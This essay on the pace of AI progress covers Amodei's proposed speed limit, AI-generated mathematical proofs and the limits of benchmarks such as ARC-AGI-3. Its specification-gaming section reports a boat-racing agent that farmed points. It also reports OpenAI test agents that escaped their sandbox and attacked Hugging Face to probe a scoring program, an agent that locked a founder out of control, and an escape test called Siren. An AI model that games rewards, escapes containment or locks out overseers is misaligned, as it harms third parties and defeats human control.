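Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had already been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

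He thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how later ones might go wrong. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

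In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He asked for laws that include a speed limit on self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

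A wait like this lengthens each pass through the loop that Ord considers important. If a pass takes three months, a 14-day wait adds about 15% and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. Anthropic's own rule therefore slows the loop only slightly, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. He also says models cannot yet build their successors without people, so the rule is a precaution against something he expects might happen soon.

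Many critics doubt this view because of who is promoting it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". A company with shares to sell does benefit if investors believe that its products will soon transform the world. But delaying a new model also costs it money, and a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, so it is sensible to look for evidence from outside the company. The testing organisation METR, which now assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, has provided some. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

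Other critics accept that the danger is near and think Amodei is doing too little about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts Anthropic can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told his followers that people must ban AI that is too powerful for them to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

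### Steep trends and unreleased models

Progress could surprise people even if the loop never becomes important. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a system can complete tasks that take a person two working days, and that length doubles every four months at a constant rate, then two years later the system will handle tasks that take 128 working days, or about half a year.

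Chan and colleagues mention a similar extrapolation, with an even shorter doubling time, in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They call such extrapolations tentative. The main objection is that a steady trend needs steadily growing inputs, which Ord expects to become too expensive. AI may also have contributed to recent trends, in which case they are not fully independent of the loop.

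People who judge AI by the products they can buy may also underestimate it, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to keep the systems that were best at research for their own use.

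However, a hidden lead doesn't by itself mean faster progress. If internal models are always six months ahead, the public sees the same rate of improvement six months late. Outsiders would miss an acceleration only if the lead grew. A company may hold a model back because it is unreliable or unsafe, so an unreleased model is not necessarily more useful. In the same interviews, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

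### Preparing for an outcome that may not happen

The argument for precaution doesn't depend on rapid growth in capabilities being likely. Suppose the chance of it is 10%, and preparing would reduce the resulting harm by a quarter. Preparing is then worth up to 2.5% of that harm, even though people will probably never need the preparations. That is a large amount if the harm could include a permanent loss of human control.

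*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. If a government waits for proof of an intelligence explosion before it prepares, the useful measures may take longer than the explosion does.

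This reasoning can justify almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Anyone using it needs a probability that people have reason to take seriously, and has to count the harm that preparing could do. Slower AI progress could delay medical cures, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its new powers by slowing down every company except a favourite. These risks make precaution a better argument for less burdensome measures than for strict limits on research. Chan and colleagues propose one of the least burdensome, which is for companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. These reports would also give researchers the data they need for a better estimate of r.

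## Whether AI systems go beyond what their developers foresaw or allowed

How well people can prepare for a new AI system depends partly on how well its developers can foresee what it will do. People who say that AI does only what its programming permits may mean that it does only what its designers foresaw, only what they allowed, or nothing beyond its training data. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others. For instance, designers can welcome an ability that surprised them, and an agent can break a rule in a way they had feared.

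### Abilities that appear without warning

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example was short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores began to climb sharply only at 13 billion weights.

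Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model has to give a five-digit number and gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, it gets the whole number right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The model may have been improving steadily while its score stayed near zero and then shot up. When the researchers gave partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

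They were probably right about many of the jumps, but a curve that looks smooth afterwards doesn't show that developers could have predicted them. A sum is only useful if every digit is right, and to predict when a model will manage that, a developer has to know beforehand which hidden measure to follow. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, as well as to the right one.

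Developers can predict some things very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training finished, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Most of these were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, while GPT-4 did very well.

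Developers still understand the pretraining penalty best. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved over the years and proposed it as a way to measure the pace of AI development. Perplexity is another form of this penalty. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better, but developers can't infer from the improvement which tasks the model can now do, and perplexity doesn't measure what reinforcement learning and a better harness will add.

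Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it once it exists. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its mathematics tests after its existing benchmarks became too easy, and gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. A company would have much less reason to run such tests if it could calculate a model's abilities in advance.

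### Open problems as a test of originality

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether AI can go beyond its training data, because people can check a proof even if nobody knew the answer before. They also have to check that the answer wasn't already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a helpful literature search, finding existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

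Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set a much stricter test. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and no human help or internet access. It can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

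People therefore supplied the questions and the harness but gave no hints. Contributors to an open library had already translated 50 of the conjectures into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the results.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In extra attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems failed.

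One of the extra solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, as do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Its cheaper disproof cost $405, which is too much to count towards the benchmark score.

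Nobody knew a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so Astra could not have copied one. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of another problem contain three distinct arguments. That would be strange if the model were reciting a single text that everyone else had overlooked.

The solutions may still combine familiar ideas in a new order. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, and that a small change to an existing method sometimes solves even a famous problem. Their warning about the proofs' originality is fair, but a proof can combine known ideas and still be original, just as a novel can be original while using familiar words.

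The scores may also understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument for one of Bloom's problems and then run out of money before writing it in a form that the checker accepts. An OpenAI model's 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture, announced in May 2026, grew to 1.2 million lines when translated into Lean, because the translation had to rebuild results that the paper could cite.

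### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

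OpenAI says it produced most of the results with one fixed procedure, using on average as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, which could contain anything from a bare question to a detailed suggestion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised people to treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Some results also didn't follow the fixed procedure, and people edited at least one paper to make it easier to read.

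Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a proof in Lean. The rest depend on human readers, who quickly found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong plus or minus sign, Retraction Watch reported, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that the company revised another 14. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

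The solutions to problems on Bloom's list are easier to judge, because somebody outside OpenAI had already written down the question and established that it was open. For much of the rest, nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI chose the problems. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model came up with them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that Adamczewski and Bloom's test leaves out. The two note that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

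Earlier results from OpenAI also owed more to people than the first announcements suggested. In August 2026 the company presented *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who read the long paper behind it told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. They had a similar complaint about the May result. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician says that she and her colleagues recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers. These complaints are about credit, but they are also evidence against the idea that the model worked everything out from nothing. The model still did more than copy, because the earlier papers had not solved the problems.

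Computing power can matter as much as ideas. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

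### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points at which a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. If he was right, mathematicians can estimate very closely how many prime numbers lie below any given number. Many regarded the hypothesis as the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

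Alpöge describes a collaboration of about six weeks in which he steered the search towards approaches he thought promising, while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He credits Claude with suggesting the length of a chain of operations on which one step depended. He also admits that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, and his account was published in the week that the company's shares went on sale. Even if it is accurate, it does not establish whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

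Alpöge released the proof in Lean, so others can check it without having to trust him. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed that every step was valid and that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, not just something that looked like it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs.

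No person yet fully understands the proof, which ran to about 17 million lines. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) quotes the mathematician Brian Conrad, who criticised Alpöge for releasing the proof without fully understanding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

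Not all specialists expected AI to reach this point so soon. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that in his lifetime and found the full result far more shocking. Alessandro Masullo may also have proved the full hypothesis, after working for nearly 12 years without AI. He had shown other mathematicians parts of his proof months earlier, and experts are still examining the 900-page draft. If his proof holds up, the hypothesis was within reach of human methods, though Claude's contribution would still be new mathematics.

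### Winning by the letter of the goal

In all these cases, people wanted the proofs. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system scores well on a goal as written but defeats its purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, describes a program that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*. Its trainers rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

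This resembles Wiener's bottle factory on a small scale. The program had no rule against going round in circles, so it defeated its designers' purpose without breaking any rules. Developers now plan for such behaviour. For example, the checker for Bloom's problems rejects a submission that proves a similar but easier statement, redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial, or assumes what it is supposed to prove.

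In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the sandbox meant to isolate them and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, the attack ended on 13 July and the company took another week to work out that its agents had probably carried it out, which is the kind of delay Wiener had worried about.

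The goal behind the attack came from people, but OpenAI didn't allow the attack. A sceptic can point out that OpenAI's staff chose to test hacking, gave the agents the tools for it and ran a great many copies at once behind a barrier that didn't hold. The agents pursued a good score, which was the goal people had given them, and pursuing a given goal too far is not the same as choosing one's own. Samuel could have described the attack as a set of subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's. All of this makes OpenAI more responsible for the attack, but failing to contain the agents is not the same as permitting what they did.

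Sometimes an ordinary explanation accounts for nearly everything an AI system did. Mowshowitz quotes the co-founder of a small company whose agent took over the other agents, froze the lead agent and locked another founder out of his main way of controlling them. The trouble started when that founder, to test a product, asked about an old security flaw and a content filter shut down the lead agent. The account comes from one user and describes a cause only "at surface level", but it shows how a harmless request and a safety measure can together produce an outcome nobody wanted.

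Single incidents can't show how often agents escape, because people hear about the dramatic cases and not about the runs in which nothing happened. Controlled tests are better for that. Anthropic has developed one called Siren, which puts agents in 26 different sandboxes with various temptations to escape, to find out what makes an escape more likely. Such a test can also measure separately whether an agent is able to escape and whether it tries, which were mixed together in the Hugging Face attack.

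### Which versions of the claim fail

| Version of the programming claim | Evidence that bears on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It does only what its designers foresaw | GPT-4's reversal of a trend; abilities that developers discover by testing | False of particular abilities, but not of broad kinds |
| It does only what they wanted or allowed | The boat race; the Hugging Face attack | False |
| It produces nothing beyond its training data | Checked proofs of open problems | False if it means copying, and otherwise it depends on which recombinations count |

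Each kind of evidence gives only weak support to the claims in other rows. Alpöge asked for the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show that an AI system disobeyed anyone. The Hugging Face attack isn't evidence that a model can go beyond its training data, because the internet contains a lot of material about hacking.

None of the evidence refutes the narrower claim that a machine never originates its own final goals. If OpenAI's model did pose some of its own mathematical problems, that would come closest to refuting it, but the model would still be like a researcher who picks a question within a project that someone else assigned.

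The broader claim about foresight also holds. Developers didn't know that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but they had known for at least ten years that a system trained to score well may cheat, and OpenAI had put its agents in a sandbox as a precaution. The company therefore can't reasonably say that nobody could have expected anything of the kind.

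## Whether test scores show general ability

A model can score highly on a test without having much general ability. It may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in training. The marking may be wrong, or the people it is compared with may have had too little time or no reason to try. Even a sound score covers only the kinds of task in the test. A score is therefore good evidence of general ability only if the test avoids these problems and its tasks vary widely. Few benchmarks come close to this. The ARC-AGI series is one of the most serious attempts, and it has had to change its format to stay useful.

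### Coloured grids

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Programs had already become superhuman at games such as Go, and he wanted a test on which stored knowledge and long practice would not help. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the smallest object. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and what inside and outside mean. Every task has a different rule, and developers can't see the tasks in the official test.

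People need about 30 seconds for a typical task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes five years in which most AI approaches failed. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the tasks, using a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose little when language models got bigger but a great deal when the models reasoned before answering, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power.

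The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid, but the rules involve several steps, and people need about five minutes per task. More than 400 untrained people helped check that every task was solvable. Models soon improved on this version too.

By then, keeping the test tasks private was no longer enough. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such tasks, the model finds little new in the private ones, even though nobody has leaked them. The foundation found a sign of such training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which colour each number stood for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the same colours ARC-AGI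 uses.

This is strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show that the data included the private tasks. Even so, by Chollet's definition, success after so much training on similar tasks is weaker evidence of intelligence. High scores on versions 1 and 2 therefore show that models can reason through these puzzles, but they reveal much less about how models would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

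### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt says that the model is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain the rules or what winning involves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones.

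The designers also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They published only 25 games and made the private ones harder and different from these, so that practising on the public games would help less. They use 55 of the private games to test frontier models and keep the other 55 for a competition.

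The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test. A player has to discover what to aim for, but the designers fixed the winning condition beforehand and the prompt asks the model to win. Success shows that a model can infer somebody else's goal, which is different from choosing its own.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (h / a)²

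Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, and a cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15.

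These rules produce very low scores for weak players. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, in four times as many actions as people took, would score about 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%, but this doesn't mean that it completed one level in 200.

### How people did

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

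A forum user called momom2 accuses the foundation of something close to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The criticism is fair of the slogan that people solve 100% and AI less than 1%, because the first figure is the share of games that somebody finished, while the second is one model's average efficiency. The formula also takes its baseline only from people who completed the level. But the gap in March was real, since people's average of 48% on the easier public games is about a hundred times Opus 4.6's score on the private ones.

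The human test was reasonably fair. The testers were members of the public who had never seen the games, and they earned about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on a game, so some might have succeeded with more time.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below are for the private games on which the foundation tests frontier models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
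|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |

Small differences between scores near zero mean little. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, lower than its predecessor's. But the rise in scores since July is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

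The last two rows show the same model on the same set of games. OpenAI had investigated the effect of the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its staff. The company found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that replaces old text with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

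The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies a similar mistake in coverage of Astra, including The Next Web's own. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

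Some harnesses make a model look more general than it is. Researchers at Duke University built one for a small set of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the gain came from strategies people put into the harness. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule is that a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but general settings that any customer can use are fair.

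The provider's harness meets that rule, so its 99.9% is a legitimate score for the model and software together. It is also the better figure for comparing Astra with people, since human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. It also exposes a weakness, because a model that must rely on its own notes does worse if it writes down the wrong things. Memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

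In that harness, at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Frontier models tend either to fail or, once they have worked out the rules, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won. Astra was far more expensive than people, however. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, compared with about $18 for a tester who solved a game.

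Astra's records of its play are also relevant to LeCun's doubts about whether language models can build and use a world model. Astra wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for the maze game that modelled the walls, the combat and the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. This is planning with a model of the environment, although a small grid with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen.

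ARC Prize called the result a step change but did not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do. Outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many invented games of the same general kind. Keeping the test games private protects against memorised solutions much better than against practice on similar games.

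The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, which also limits what the scores can show. A low score on such tasks makes AI look narrower than it is, and a perfect score shows only that AI has caught up with people on those tasks. OpenAI released a newer model in November (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but ARC-AGI-3 scores with the provider's harness are already too close to the maximum to show much improvement.

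### Wrong answers in the answer key

New tasks are of little use if they are marked incorrectly. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, therefore estimates that a model could score at most about 93% without cheating. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but since 2024 frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them may be noise.

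FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with definite answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the test after finding errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath. The two scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that solved 97.6% of the rest would have scored over 50%.

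Leakage is a more serious concern, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI withholds some of the solutions as a check. Astra's proofs of previously unsettled conjectures also make its mathematical skill much more believable. But there is still plenty of research that Astra can't do, despite its near-perfect results on research-level exercises. An early version solved only 3% of Bloom's open Erdős problems in the benchmark run.

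SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether a model's repair works. It is called "Verified" because OpenAI had programmers screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test can require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

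That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a good programmer who couldn't see the tests might struggle to score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass even an unfair test, because the test was written around that repair. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability. The benchmark can't reliably show which of the best models is the better programmer, though this doesn't mean that they program badly.

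### Uneven ability

A model can do very well on one valid test and much worse on another. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. Some of the OSWorld tasks are long, and it is hard to know how bad 72.6% is without a human score. Even so, few people would guess from the math score that Astra would fail more than a quarter of the computer tasks.

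A car-repair test gives a more extreme example. In November 2026 Partly (2026), a company that sells AI to repair shops, gave models a car's identification number and access to the web, and asked for the exact variant. Claude Fable 5.2, the best general model, was right for 20% of cars. Expert reviewers were right on their first attempt for 232 of 250 (93%). Partly was advertising its own model, which has licensed data from manufacturers. The general models may therefore have lacked information more than ability, but either would be a problem for someone who wants to use one in a repair shop.

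Examples like these go out of date quickly. In 2025, critics often pointed out that models able to solve olympiad problems couldn't reliably read an analogue clock. That failure is not evidence about a model released in late 2026, and developers can often remove a single weakness by training on it. A sceptic makes a much better case with a new test of a current model, especially if it shows a pattern of failures.

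*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and training software can check their answers exactly. It calls "jagged" an imprecise word for this pattern. The explanation fits the strong results in mathematics and programming. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is some evidence against it, unless OpenAI trained the model on many similar games.

Most benchmarks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Lee notes that they use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check. At work, tasks depend on other people, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. A model's test scores can therefore improve more than its usefulness. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's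 impression of usefulness, which few benchmarks measure.

### How much better is a better model?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that nobody has a measure of AI capability with equal intervals. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. On a benchmark, going from 40% to 50% may take much more improvement than going from 85% to 95%, or much less. Similarly, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

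The gap between two ARC-AGI-3 scores depends partly on the scoring formula, which squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. Suppose two models complete every level, one with twice as many actions as people and the other with 1.25 times as many. They score 25% and 64%, but without squaring they would score 50% and 80%. The second model's score is 2.6 times the first's with squaring and 1.6 times without it. The foundation squared the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily, which is sensible, but that doesn't make 64% the true amount of ability. For the same reason, the rise from 0.50% for Opus 4.6 to 62.7% for Astra doesn't mean that Astra is 125 times as capable.

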